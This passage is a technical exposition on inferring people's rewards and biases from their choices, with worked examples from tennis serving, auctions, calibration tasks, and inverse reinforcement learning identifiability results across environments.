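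For each pairing, they estimated how often a serve in each direction lands in and how often the server then wins the rally. These probabilities could vary with the side of the court, between first and second serves, and with the direction of earlier serves. From them one can compute W(x, d), the chance of winning the game after serving in direction d at score x. For a first serve,

W(x, d) = P(in) · [P(win) · W(point won) + (1 − P(win)) · W(point lost)] + (1 − P(in)) · W(second serve),

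where P(win) is the chance of winning the rally once the serve is in. On a second serve, a miss loses the point.

A tennis server has to be unpredictable, so the best strategy normally mixes directions. If both players are choosing well, every direction the server uses should give the same chance of winning, since otherwise he would use the better one more often. Suppose a server splits his second serves evenly between left and right, but wins 50% of those points on the left and 42% on the right. If he wants only to win, and his choices contain little noise, he must wrongly believe that the two directions are about equally good. Because the researchers know the reward R, they can use his choices to infer his beliefs, which are the T inside the planner. The student with the planning fallacy also goes wrong in T.

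Anderson and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that the chances of winning the point were equal for nine of the ten pairings. They then computed the best possible serving strategy against an opponent who doesn't adapt. That strategy would raise Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Djokovic from 71% to about 92%, and Federer's against Djokovic from 82% to 88%.

To find out why the players fall short, the researchers fitted models of servers who plan ahead for the whole game, for the current point, or only for the current serve. They required one set of probabilities to fit both where a player served and what happened next. The full-game model reproduced the serve directions, but only by making servers too pessimistic. It implied that Nadal had a 64% chance of winning a game when serving to Federer, but he won 79% of those games. Models with shorter planning usually fitted better,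 and a server with correct beliefs loses almost nothing by planning one point at a time. Anderson and colleagues conclude that these players optimise well but misjudge their own and their opponents' strengths.

The size of the gains is less certain than their existence. Anderson and colleagues estimate 44 parameters for each pairing, typically from only 100 to 200 service games. A strategy that always picks the direction with the best estimated odds will tend to pick directions that happened to do well in the sample. They tested for this by redrawing the probabilities 500 times, but they centred the draws on the same estimates that the strategy exploits. Trying the strategy on matches left out of the estimation would be a better test. In *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) analysed nearly half a million serves and found that men's win rates fit the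 theory very closely. Anderson and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to the fact that their own model accounts for earlier serves. When it doesn't, they reject equal chances for only two of their ten pairings.

### Rewards the observer did not record

A tennis player may want something besides winning. Dupuy (2026), in *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, uses the same match records but makes the opposite assumption, that servers optimise perfectly and may enjoy winning a long rally more than winning with an unreturned serve. His subject is how much risk they take with the serve. In his model a player maximises

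P(win the point) + δ · P(win the point after a rally),

where δ is the extra value of a rally. A player with a positive δ serves more cautiously than winning requires. Dupuy estimates a positive δ for 119 of 151 players, and 76 of these estimates are statistically significant. Only three players have a significantly negative one. Without this taste, he calculates, players would win about 0.4 percentage points more of the points on their own serve, worth about $33,000 in expected prize money at the 2025 US Open.

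Klaassen and Magnus had earlier treated the same departures from winning play as inefficiency, and we can't tell from the serves alone which reading is right. Dupuy cites players who say they want to enjoy themselves, and notes that top players spend about 90% of their practice on rallies even though servers win about 45% of their points with unreturned serves. But practising rallies also helps a player win them, so the practice figure is weak evidence of enjoyment. It is also plausible that players don't know which style of serving wins more points. A server who wins 65% of points would have to play more than 100,000 points with each style before a difference of 0.4 percentage points stood out from chance. Showing players the figures would test the two readings directly, since a player should change his serve if he was mistaken but not if he loves rallies.

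A preference as strong as the one Dupuy finds could not explain the errors in serve direction. The smallest possible gain among the ten pairings, Federer's against Djokovic, would be equivalent to winning about four more points in every hundred if every point were equally hard to win. Federer would have to enjoy his current pattern of serves enough to give up ten times as much as Dupuy's average player does. The main finding therefore holds even if the assumption that players want to win is slightly wrong, provided the estimated gains are roughly right.

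In other tasks a hidden reward can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a participant can solve an easy puzzle for €3 or a hard one for more. When the hard puzzle pays €5 they choose it 27% of the time, and when it pays €6 they choose it half the time. The log-odds are −1 and 0, so β is 1 per euro, and the participant needs an extra €3 to take on the hard puzzle. In truth they choose sensibly, and the additional effort costs them €3. With Δ for the difference in pay, the log-odds of the hard puzzle are

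β(Δ − c), where c = 3 is the cost of effort.

An observer who recorded only the money would fit β(Δ − b) and report a bias of b = 3 towards easy options. The two formulas are identical, so the observer could not detect the error by using more puzzles of this kind.

At home, the same person orders dinner 88% of the time and otherwise cooks, which takes as much effort as the hard puzzle. The log-odds are about 2, so ordering is worth €2 more to them than cooking, counting the effort of cooking. The observer subtracts the supposed bias and gets 2 − 3 = −1. An assistant acting on this result would cancel the order and make the person cook. The observer would have got the right answer by assuming β = 1 without calibrating.

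Boredom causes a different error. Suppose a bored participant picks the worse option in one out of ten questions, just for variety, when €10 is at stake. The observer will estimate β at ln(9)/10, or 0.22 per euro. The tea drinker of the previous section chose tea 88% of the time, which implies a preference worth about €9 under that β, but €2 under the right one. Pride can bias choices in the opposite direction to effort, for instance if a participant takes the hard puzzle at a loss to look clever.

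### Risk attitudes and flat payoffs

Money is a poorer measure of reward when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a bidder in a sealed-bid auction values the prize at €9 and pays their own bid if they win. Their only rival's bid is equally likely to be anything from €0 to €10. A bid of x wins with probability x/10, so its expected profit is (x/10)(9 − x), which is highest at €4.50, but the bidder offers €6.

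One explanation is that the bidder dislikes risk. If their utility is the square root of their profit, they maximise x√(9 − x), and the best bid is €6. Another is that they misjudge the odds. If they treat the probability of winning as its square, they maximise x²(9 − x), and the best bid is again €6. The two explanations predict the same bid for any value of the prize. Haruvy, Heinrich and Walker note this equivalence between risk aversion and distorted probabilities in first-price auctions. Dislike of risk is arguably part of what the bidder wants, while misjudging the odds is a mistake. An observer who assumes that utility is proportional to money will call both errors.

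The tennis study avoids this problem because a game has only two outcomes. As long as a player prefers winning to losing, maximising expected utility means maximising the chance of winning. Experimenters can also limit the outcomes to two by paying participants in chances to win a single prize.

In the same auction, a bid of €5.50 is €1 too high for someone who cares only about expected profit, but it lowers that profit only from €2.03 to €1.93. Harrison (1989), in *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, argued that experimenters should judge bidders by the expected payoff they give up, not by how far their bids are from the prediction. By that standard, he concluded, the evidence against simple models of bidding was too weak to reject them. Cox, Smith and Walker, in a comment with the same title, disputed the premise that payoffs are the more natural test and objected that he re-examined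 only a small part of the evidence. Harrison later applied his standard to well-known experiments against expected utility theory and found that few of the anomalies survived. He also acknowledged a difficulty with the standard, which is that some suboptimal choices will always fall below whatever minimum loss one requires.

As in the earlier example with a 10-cent payoff gap, such choices contain little information about β. Flat payoffs also make dominance fragile, since any motive that adds ten cents to the value of the higher bid cancels the loss. But flat payoffs don't explain why the errors go one way. In this auction, bidding €1 too little costs as much as bidding €1 too much, so careless bidders should err in both directions. Experimenters have repeatedly found bids above the risk-neutral prediction, which suggests a systematic cause, either a bias or an unrecorded reward.

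### Checking a reward that seems known

Experimenters can test for many of these problems. The person in the previous section was indifferent between €6 now and €10 later, which the observer explained by a weight of 0.6 on later payoffs. Two other explanations fit equally well. The person may have to travel back to the laboratory for the later payment, which would cost them €4. Or they may have misread the instructions and believe that the later payment arrives only 60% of the time, and so value it at €6. The table gives the immediate payment that would match the later one under each explanation.

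| Explanation | Stakes raised to €100 later | €10 later, instructions clarified | €10 later, paid by bank transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of 0.6 on later payoffs | €60 | €6 | €6 |
| Trip costing €4 | €96 | €6 | €10 |
| Belief that payment is only 60% likely | €60 | €10 | €6 |

Larger payments reveal the trip's effect because its cost stays the same as they grow. They don't reveal the misreading, which lowers the value participants place on every later payment by the same proportion, just as a real bias would. To detect the misreading, the experimenter needs a comprehension test, which might ask participants to work out what they would receive, and when, for several possible choices. The handbook chapter *Incentives* discusses such misreadings as "game form misconception". It also warns about payment rules that give people a reason to misstate their preferences. For example, if the experimenter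 pays for every answer, a cautious participant can balance a risky answer with a safe one, so neither shows what they would have chosen if that question were the only one.

If the experimenter drops everyone who fails a comprehension test, the people who remain are probably more careful than average, and their β will be too high for the rest. Passing the test also shows only that participants understand the payment, not that they care about it.

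Switching to bank transfer creates a second calibration task that removes the trip, and with it the suspected motive. Two tasks that both required a trip would give the same misleading weight of 0.6. If the tasks give different weights, the observer learns that either a reward is wrong or the planner has changed, but needs further checks to tell which.

### Whether a known reward is itself an assumption

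Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also applies to calibration tasks. Whatever a participant does for money, the behavior is consistent with wanting to earn as little as possible under some planner. Offering €10 for a token changes the participant's environment, but the money is a reward only if the participant wants it. Calling a reward known therefore looks like the same sort of normative assumption that calibration was supposed to replace.

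Treating a reward as known is an assumption, but a weaker one than assuming a planner. An assumed planner has to describe how the person chooses on the target task, where nobody knows the reward and errors are hardest to notice. A known reward has to be right only on a task that the observer picked because its aim is obvious. Hardly anyone doubts that Djokovic wants to win his service games, while economists still disagree about how people weigh risks. Experimenters can also bring the assumption about the reward closer to true, by paying people more or sending the money to their homes, but they can't make people follow the Boltzmann formula.

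The assumption is also easier to check, though never in isolation. Smith (2002) points out in *Method in Experiment* that every experiment tests its main hypothesis together with auxiliary ones, such as that the payoffs are adequate and the instructions clear. When a prediction fails, any of these hypotheses may be wrong. Anderson and colleagues hold the reward fixed and find mistaken beliefs, while Dupuy holds the planner fixed and finds an extra reward. The checks in the table similarly assume that a person who faces a €4 trip otherwise chooses sensibly. They can rule out ordinary alternatives, such as a trip or a misreading, but not a planner constructed to produce the same choices as one of these.

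They also cannot show what counts as a mistake. In the puzzle example, an experimenter could remove the effort, see the preference for the easy puzzle disappear, and correctly conclude that effort was the cause. The observer would still have to decide whether the person's dislike of effort belongs in the reward or is a bias to correct, and the assistant's decision about dinner depends on the answer.

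## Experiments that learn the demonstrator first and the reward second

In the worked examples so far, the observer knew what kind of mistake to look for and used the calibration task only to measure one or two numbers. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tested an observer that learns the whole planner from thousands of tasks with known rewards, without a list of biases to choose from. All their demonstrators were simulated. Experiments with real people have estimated much simpler things, such as a single β or the speed at which a player seems to think a game runs.

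### Learning a whole planner

The planner in this experiment is a neural network, which is a formula with many adjustable numbers called weights. It takes an environment M and a reward function R and returns a policy. The network imitates value iteration, the standard algorithm for computing Q, which starts from rough values and repeatedly applies the equation for Q. The observer can calculate how a small change in any weight or reward would change the policy. The observer can therefore match the network's policy to the demonstrator's by adjusting either the weights or the rewards while holding the other fixed.

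Algorithm 1 does these two things in order. Write f_θ for the network with weights θ, and L for the mismatch between two policies.

1. Choose θ to minimise Σ L(f_θ(Mᵢ, Rᵢ), πᵢ) over the tasks with known rewards.
2. Freeze θ. On each target task, choose R to minimise L(f_θ(M, R), π).

The first step maximises the calibration likelihood over a network's weights instead of β and b. The second step treats the fitted weights as exact.

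Algorithm 2 uses no known rewards and assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. The observer first trains the network to copy a simulated optimal agent, then uses the network to make a first guess at every reward. Next, it adjusts the network's weights and the rewards together to fit the demonstrator's behaviour. Starting near optimality should keep the search away from the negative planner. Shah told Filan that this was the first approach he thought of, and agreed that penalising departures from the optimal weights might be easier to control.

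Both algorithms also need the planner to stay the same from task to task. The simulations guarantee this, because each demonstrator is a fixed program.

The environments were random 14×14 grids with walls, where seven squares carried a reward or a penalty and moves sometimes slipped sideways. Five of the demonstrators were biased, and two of these were hyperbolic discounters, one naive about future temptation and one sophisticated enough to plan around it. A myopic demonstrator planned only a few steps ahead. An overconfident one overestimated the chance that a move would have its most likely result, and an underconfident one underestimated it. Shah and colleagues added an unbiased demonstrator, then made a noisy version of all six using the Boltzmann formula, for a total of twelve.

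For each demonstrator, the observer saw 8,000 complete policies. Under Algorithm 1, it was given the rewards for 7,000 and had to infer the rewards for the other 1,000. To score an inferred reward, the researchers computed the best policy for it and measured how much of the attainable true reward that policy earned. They compared the two algorithms with observers that assumed the demonstrator chose optimally or followed a Boltzmann model. These observers used the same kind of network, trained on simulated agents of the assumed type, so that the network's imperfections affected every method.

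The table gives the share of attainable reward, averaged separately over the six noiseless demonstrators, the six noisy ones and all twelve. The Algorithm 2 row comes from the column Shah and colleagues label "Joint w/ init".

| Observer's method | Noiseless | Noisy | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 (known rewards) | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Algorithm 2 (optimal start) | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
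| Assume Boltzmann choice | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Assume optimality | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Algorithm 2 without the optimal start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Exact planner, no network, assuming optimality | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

Without the optimal start, Algorithm 2 earned almost no reward, scoring 2.6% for each of the twelve demonstrators, which suggests that the rewards it inferred were unrelated to the behaviour. Yet when the walls moved and the rewards stayed the same, it predicted 72% of the unbiased demonstrator's moves correctly, compared with 62% for Algorithm 1. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows for this combination of a good fit and a worthless reward.

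### Where the known rewards helped

On average, both learning methods beat both fixed assumptions. But when the demonstrators were noiseless, Algorithm 1 did no better than assuming optimality, even though it had 7,000 known rewards and five of the six demonstrators were biased. Much of its overall lead came from learning whether the demonstrator was noisy, which is far easier than learning a bias. An observer who knew only whether each demonstrator was noisy would have averaged 85.7% by assuming optimality for the noiseless ones and Boltzmann choice for the noisy ones, less than four points below Algorithm 1.

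Nearly all of the remaining gap comes from two demonstrators, the noisy hyperbolic discounters. For the naive one, Algorithm 1 earned 98.5% of the attainable reward, against 77.3% for an observer who assumed Boltzmann choice. For the sophisticated one, the figures were 98.8% and 74.5%. Over the other ten, the gains and losses roughly cancel. Calibration did worst on overconfidence. It earned 79.2% for the noisy overconfident demonstrator, where assuming Boltzmann choice earned 84.1%, and 82.1% for the noiseless one, where assuming optimality earned 87.5%. The first difference could be due to chance, since both figures are uncertain by 2.3 points, but the second is less likely to be.

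Shah told Filan that he had expected known rewards to help much more than they did. Algorithm 2, which had no known rewards, finished only three points behind Algorithm 1, and was slightly ahead when the same two discounters were excluded. Most of these demonstrators were close to optimal, so Algorithm 2 benefited from assuming that they were, which Algorithm 1 did not do. Shah and colleagues didn't test a method that started from this assumption and also used known rewards.

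The scoring also hides some errors. Shah explained that the score depended mostly on finding the most valuable square in the grid. A noiseless demonstrator usually walks to that square and stays there, so even an observer with the wrong planner can find it. An assistant that has to weigh one good thing against another would also need to know the sizes of the rewards, and a high score doesn't show that the observer inferred those correctly.

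### Whether the neural network was to blame

Shah and colleagues reached a mostly negative verdict. They concluded that the benefit of learning the planner was "dwarfed" by the loss from using a network in place of an exact planner. To measure that loss, they replaced the network with an exact calculation for an optimal demonstrator, changed only enough to make it differentiable. When the demonstrator really was optimal and noiseless, the exact planner earned 98.1% and Algorithm 1 earned 86.9%. (They put Algorithm 2 at 86.2% in the text, but their appendix lists that number under "Coord w/ init", a variant that trains the planner and the rewards in turn. The figure under "Joint w/ init", which matches their description of Algorithm 2, is 88.5%.)

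The exact planner also beat Algorithm 1 for all five biased demonstrators without noise, although its assumption of optimality was false for each of them. In those cases, the slightly wrong assumption did less harm than the network's imprecision. The network may have been imprecise partly because it was too shallow. Shah told Filan that it probably could not look far enough ahead to represent optimal planning exactly.

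The comparison reverses when the demonstrator is noisy. For the unbiased noisy demonstrator, the same exact planner earned 8.7% and Algorithm 1 earned 91.4%. The exact planner was also well behind on average across all twelve demonstrators. The earlier conclusion therefore holds for an observer who already knows that the demonstrator makes almost no random errors, which is rarely true of people. An exact planner that allowed for noise would have been a stronger baseline for the noisy demonstrators, but Shah and colleagues did not report one.

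A more recent result suggests that the known rewards contained enough information and that Algorithm 1 used it poorly. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) reran the benchmark with a network trained on the same kind of data to predict a reward directly from a policy, without a planner. Over 30 runs, the network matched or beat Algorithm 1 for every demonstrator and came close to the maximum score. They conjecture that Algorithm 1 loses accuracy because it first approximates the planner and then searches backwards through it for a reward.

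Leaving out the planner has a cost, however. A planner describes how rewards lead to behaviour, so an observer can combine it with any prior over rewards. A direct map from behaviour to reward absorbs whatever prior the calibration tasks happened to have. Suppose a person picks the better of two options 73% of the time, and the left option is better in 90% of the calibration tasks. When this person goes right, right is the better option in only 23% of cases:

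0.1 × 0.73 / (0.1 × 0.73 + 0.9 × 0.27) ≈ 0.23.

The network will therefore learn to guess that left is better even when the person goes right. If each side is equally likely to be better on the target tasks, the correct figure is 73%. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that their method converges on the best possible inference as data accumulate, but only if the target tasks come from the same distribution as the calibration tasks. People's rewards at home are unlikely to be distributed like an experimenter's payments.

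Schwarzer and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated robot arm with scripted demonstrators. One demonstrator reached towards the place where an object should go but never picked the object up. A robot trained on the rewards inferred from these gestures scored 0.82 for closeness to the goal, where 0 is the starting distance and 1 is the goal. A robot trained on the true rewards scored 0.90, and methods that imitate the demonstrator scored about zero.

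The method worked well even when scripted demonstrators reached for the wrong place, including the mirror image of the goal. Random movements were a bigger problem, because the observer can correct for a consistent error once it has learned it, but noise destroys information about the goal. This is encouraging for calibration, since the negative planner is the extreme case of a consistent error.

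The amount of data is more of an obstacle, because nobody could persuade one person to complete 7,000 tasks. When Schwarzer and colleagues cut the number of training tasks from 1,280 to 80 for one of the difficult demonstrators, the score for reaching a target fell only from 0.93 to 0.81, but the score for picking up and placing an object fell from 0.78 to 0.50. Collecting ten demonstrations for each of 80 tasks might be feasible with a patient volunteer, though only for simple goals.

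### Fitting the noise in people's answers

With so little data per person, most experimenters have estimated a few parameters instead of a whole planner. Ghosal and colleagues estimate only β, but they do it separately for each way a person can tell a robot what they want. The person can demonstrate a route, compare two routes, or watch the robot and decide when to stop it. Steering through a grid under time pressure is harder than saying which of two routes is better, so β need not be the same for both.

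In the simulations, an observer who fitted β did much better than one who assumed β = 1 when the demonstrator was noisier than that. Fitting β also helped with some biases that the Boltzmann formula does not include. One demonstrator was short-sighted and also judged routes mainly by their most intense moments. Average regret, scaled so that 0 is the best possible result and 1 is no better than moving at random, was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with a fitted β, and 0.05 for an observer who knew both biases exactly. Fitting gave no improvement for demonstrators who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. The fitted β for these demonstrators varies with the reward.

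The observer can also use a fitted β to choose what kind of question to ask. A demonstration is usually more informative than a comparison when β is high, because the person has picked one route out of all possible routes. A person with a low β will often wander along a route that reveals little about any reward, so a comparison can be more informative, because the observer can choose two routes that differ in a way that matters. Ghosal and colleagues found this reversal even when β was the same for both kinds of question.

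The researchers then tried the method on seven people. Each person played on a 10×10 grid of coloured tiles and could see how many points each colour was worth. When demonstrating, they steered with arrow keys at six steps a second, and if they didn't press a key in time, they kept moving in the same direction. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five sets of points. The researchers fitted β on four of the sets and used it to infer the fifth, repeating this until they had inferred each set once, for a total of 35 trials.

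Fitting β improved the rewards inferred from demonstrations (p = 0.02). It made no clear difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), where people were already close to perfect. The improvement was largest when the observer could choose between the two kinds of question (p = 0.0001). The 35 trials come from seven people, and each person's five trials share most of their calibration data, so a test that treats the trials as independent will overstate the evidence.

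It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from calibrating each person individually, because Ghosal and colleagues do not report a comparison with a single β fitted to all seven people. The default β of 1 may simply have been a poor choice for the points in this game. If a shared β had worked as well, an observer could skip individual calibration.

Ghosal and colleagues paid participants $20 an hour whatever they scored, so the payment fails Smith's condition of saliency. The study depends on people adopting the points on the screen as their goal. The researchers acknowledge this, and write of having to "incept" a reward into someone's head. They assigned the fifth reward just as they had the other four, which let them check the answer but meant that the experiment did not infer anything the participants wanted for themselves.

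### Testing the formula as well as the number

Calibration can also show that the choice formula itself is wrong. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, taught 50 people the rewards in a grid game and collected 1,812 judgements about which of two short stretches of play was better. Most work on comparisons assumes that people add up the rewards within each stretch and apply the Boltzmann formula to the totals. Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge how well the player chose, measured by regret. When moves have certain results, the regret of a stretch is

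V(start) − [rewards collected + V(end)],

where V is the total reward that perfect play would earn from that position onwards.

Suppose a player loses 1 point for each step until they reach a goal. Two players start five steps from the goal and each take two steps. The first ends three steps from the goal, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second walks the wrong way and ends seven steps from the goal, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Both have a total of −2 points, so the formula based on totals predicts that people will be split evenly between them, whatever β is. With β = 1, the formula based on regret predicts that 98% will prefer the first player.

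An observer who fitted β to many pairs like these, using the formula based on totals, could not account for the preference. Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's judgements better. It also led to inferred rewards whose best policies tended to earn more under the true reward. The regret formula assumes that people can recognise good play, which is plausible for a game they have just learned but less so for a task in which they are not experts.

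*Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay, 2021) used calibration to correct people's actions directly. In a driving simulator, 34 people watched twelve recorded drives towards an orange ball and turned a steering wheel to show how the car should have moved. A path-planning program supplied the correct steering at each moment. A network used the differences to learn a short numerical description of each person's style, which corresponded closely to how late and how far they turned the wheel. The network improved their steering signals by 63% on a drive left out of training.

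This is good evidence that some of a person's errors are consistent enough to measure and remove, at least across very similar drives. The goal was the same throughout, so the result doesn't show whether rewards can be inferred. Schrum and colleagues point out that the method assumes a single right answer. If a driver preferred a scenic route, the network would treat that preference as an error and correct it.

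### Learning what a person believes about the controls

Some people make poor choices because they misunderstand how their actions work. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, assume that a person follows the Boltzmann formula but plans with mistaken dynamics T̂ in place of the true T. For each calibration task i, with known reward Rᵢ, the person's values satisfy

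Qᵢ(s, a) = Σ T̂(s′ | s, a) [Rᵢ(s, a, s′) + γ Vᵢ(s′)], where Vᵢ(s′) = ln Σ exp Qᵢ(s′, a′).

The observer looks for the single T̂ that makes the person's actions across all the calibration tasks most likely. Each task has its own Q.

One task is not enough, because if a person always heads for the same square, the observer can explain any action by supposing that the person believes it leads straight there. With a second target, the observer must use the same T̂ to explain why the person now acts differently. Reddy and colleagues ran simulations on a 7×7 grid, where each of the 49 squares could be the target, and their estimates of T̂ became more accurate as they added tasks.

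They used this grid to test the full two-stage method. The simulated user had the direction buttons mixed up, for instance pressing "left" to go left when that button moved them down. An observer who assumes the user understands the buttons will conclude they want to go down. Standard inverse reinforcement learning using the true dynamics failed to recover the user's reward. It succeeded when it instead used T̂, which the observer had first learned from tasks with known targets. A method that estimated the beliefs and the reward together, without known targets, did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method.

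Reddy and colleagues also ran a study with 12 people, who played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player uses three thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each person played 45 rounds without help, with nine possible landing sites. The players crashed often, and their actions would have made more sense in a slower version of the game. In another 45 rounds, a program worked out where each action would have taken the craft in the slower game, then chose the action that would come closest to that result in the real one. With this help, players landed successfully far more often and crashed far less (p < 0.0001 for both). On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

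The program never inferred a reward, so the human study tests only the first stage. It also didn't test individual calibration, because the researchers trained each player's assistance on the unassisted play of earlier participants. They did this because half of the players might start with the assisted rounds. They report that training afterwards on the player's own rounds produced the same model.

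The success of the assistance also doesn't prove that players held a false belief about the game's speed. Someone who understands the physics perfectly but reacts late could make the same errors. With assistance, the craft moved 30% more slowly on average, which would probably make the game easier for anyone. A fairer test would compare the assistance with a version of the game that simply ran more slowly.

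## What changing the dynamics reveals

An observer who has no task with a known reward can change how the environment responds to a person's actions and see whether the person acts differently. For example, if a man walks to work by the river and a new road opens a shorter route, his next choice is evidence about whether he likes the river or short walks. The mathematics is clearest when the observer knows the planner and needs to infer only the reward. When parts of the planner are also unknown, the observer can identify some of them by varying the dynamics, but not others.

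### Every reward that fits one policy

Suppose a person spends each hour either at home or in a park across a footbridge. At the end of each hour they choose whether to stay or cross. The observer knows that the person follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 and γ = 0.5. From either place, the person chooses the park 62% of the time.

The person may simply like the park. If each hour there earns a reward of 1, being in the park is worth 1 more than being at home. Discounting reduces this to 0.5 when the person chooses, and log-odds of 0.5 correspond to 62%. But the same behaviour fits someone who doesn't care where they are, enjoys the walk to the park (a reward of 1) and dislikes the walk home (−1). For them, being in the park is worth 1 less than being at home, because the only walk available from the park is the unpleasant one. After discounting, walking to the park is therefore worth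 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 more than staying at home, which again gives 62%. Staying in the park is likewise worth 0.5 more than walking home.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a formula for every reward that fits a given policy:

R(s, a) = (1/β) ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

Here v(s) is the value of state s to a person who expects to keep choosing noisily. The formula comes from writing out Q(s, a) in the Boltzmann model, ln π(a | s) = β[Q(s, a) − v(s)], and solving for the reward.

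The observer knows everything on the right except v. Cao and colleagues prove that v can be any list of numbers, one for each state, and that each list gives exactly one reward that fits. Setting v to zero everywhere gives ln π, the wrong-but-perfect reward from the first section. With two states, v has two free numbers, one of which only adds a constant to the reward, while the other shifts the explanation from liking the park to liking the walk.

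### Adding a second environment

Now suppose the bridge is closed half the time, and the person finds out whether it is open only on reaching it. If it is closed, they have to turn back, but they still get whatever they get from the walk. Someone who likes the park now has less reason to set out, and chooses the park 58% of the time. The walker chooses it 66% of the time, because they can enjoy setting out with less risk of being stuck in the park. The two explanations predicted the same choices when the bridge was always open, but one set of choices with the bridge closed half the time is enough to tell them apart.

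In general, the formula must give the same reward in both environments. Writing it out for each and subtracting gives one equation for every state and action:

v₁(s) − γ Σ T₁(s′ | s, a) v₁(s′) − v₂(s) + γ Σ T₂(s′ | s, a) v₂(s′) = (1/β) [ln π₂(a | s) − ln π₁(a | s)].

The observer knows the right-hand side, and the left-hand side is linear in the unknown values. That makes |S||A| equations in 2|S| unknowns.

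Suppose the observer sees 62% with the bridge open and 58% with it half closed, which are log-odds of 1/2 and 1/3. Let g₁ and g₂ be the amounts by which the park is worth more than home in the two environments. Measuring every reward relative to staying at home leaves three equations:

- crossing from home: 1/2 − g₁/2 = 1/3 − g₂/4
- staying in the park: 1/2 + g₁/2 = 1/3 + g₂/2
- crossing from the park: g₁ = 3g₂/4

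The only solution is g₁ = 1 and g₂ = 4/3. Substituting these values back in gives a reward of 0 for crossing from home and 1 for either action in the park, so the person likes the park and doesn't mind the walk.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano et al., 2022) turns this into a test that an observer can run before watching anyone. For each action a, the observer places I − γTₐ for the first environment beside I − γTₐ for the second, where Tₐ is the matrix of transition probabilities and I is the identity matrix. The observer then stacks the results for all the actions into one matrix. The two environments determine the reward up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where the rank is the number of independent equations. The rank can never reach 2|S|, because adding a constant to every reward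 changes no choice. In the bridge example the rank is 3, as required.

### Environments that differ without helping

A large change in the dynamics can still be useless. Suppose the bridge is always open, but half the time a friend decides where they both spend the next hour, whatever the person chose. In one environment the friend picks the park 20% of the time, and in the other 80%. For every state and action, the chance of ending up in the park is 30 percentage points higher in the second environment. A person who likes the park chooses it 56% of the time in both, because choosing it raises their chance of ending up there by the same amount in each.

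Someone else may not care about the park at all, but get a reward of 0.25 from choosing it to please the friend. This person also chooses the park 56% of the time in both environments. The rank is only 2, so the observer cannot tell the two people apart, however long they watch.

Rolland and colleagues found that the rank condition held in all 100 trials with randomly generated dynamics, 18 states and five actions. When it fails, the cause is usually some structure in the environment. They prove that one common structure always makes it fail: a variable that depends only on its own past, such as the weather. If a person gets an extra reward on sunny days whatever they do, it never affects their choices, because they can't affect the weather. Their behavior therefore can't show whether they like sunshine for its own sake, however many environments they are observed in.

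Demonstrations may be enough to find the right policy in a new environment even when they don't fully determine the reward. Rolland and colleagues simulated a grid in which a random wind pushed the demonstrator around. They could not recover the reward, but once they had observed four wind patterns, the rewards that fitted all four also produced the right policy under a new pattern. They prove that rewards fitted in two environments are guaranteed to give the best policy in a third exactly when watching the demonstrator there would reveal nothing more about the reward. Economists often need only to predict what people will do in a new environment. Rawat and Rust describe how researchers estimated Danish drivers' preferences under a very high tax on new cars and used them to predict the effects of lower taxes that Denmark had hardly ever tried. However, an assistant that could move someone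 to a sunnier city would need the part of the reward that their choices never revealed.

An observer can also assume more about the reward. In a 400-state model of a firm's investment, Rolland and colleagues found a rank of 552, well below the 799 required. When they assumed the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities, such as sales and the value of the firm's capital, two environments determined the weights exactly.

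### How different the environments should be

The rank condition assumes unlimited data and exact knowledge of the dynamics. With real data, two environments can satisfy it and still be too similar to be useful. The table shows how often each kind of person would choose the park with an open bridge and with one that is sometimes closed.

| Bridge closed | Likes the park | Likes the walk there, dislikes the walk back | Second principal angle |
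|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 61.6% | 62.9% | 1.2° |
| 50% of the time | 58.3% | 66.1% | 8.1° |
| Always | 50.0% | 73.1% | 26.6° |

All three closures satisfy the rank condition, but the observer would need about 40 times as many choices to tell the two people apart when the bridge is closed 10% of the time as when it is closed 50% of the time. Errors in the estimated dynamics also make the two people harder to tell apart. Rolland and colleagues give a stricter version of their test for this case, which requires the equations to be independent by a margin that grows with the error.

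The last column is a measure from *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). In any environment, the changes to the reward that leave behaviour the same form a flat space, like a line or a plane. Principal angles measure how much two such spaces differ in direction. The smallest angle is always zero, because adding a constant to the reward doesn't change behaviour in either environment. The second angle measures how much the spaces differ otherwise, and it is also zero in the example with the friend. The paper proves that the larger this angle is, the better a reward learned from the two environments will work in a new one.

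*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that if the largest angle between two environments is small, a reward learned in one is guaranteed to work in the other. So an observer who wants to predict what someone will do under slightly different conditions may not need a second environment.

More demonstrations from the same environments cannot replace demonstrations from varied ones. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the squared error in an inferred reward is roughly inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations. But they weight the error by how strongly each part of the reward affects behaviour. A part that has no effect on behaviour in the environments demonstrated gets no weight, and no amount of data from those environments improves the estimate of it.

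### Choosing the environments

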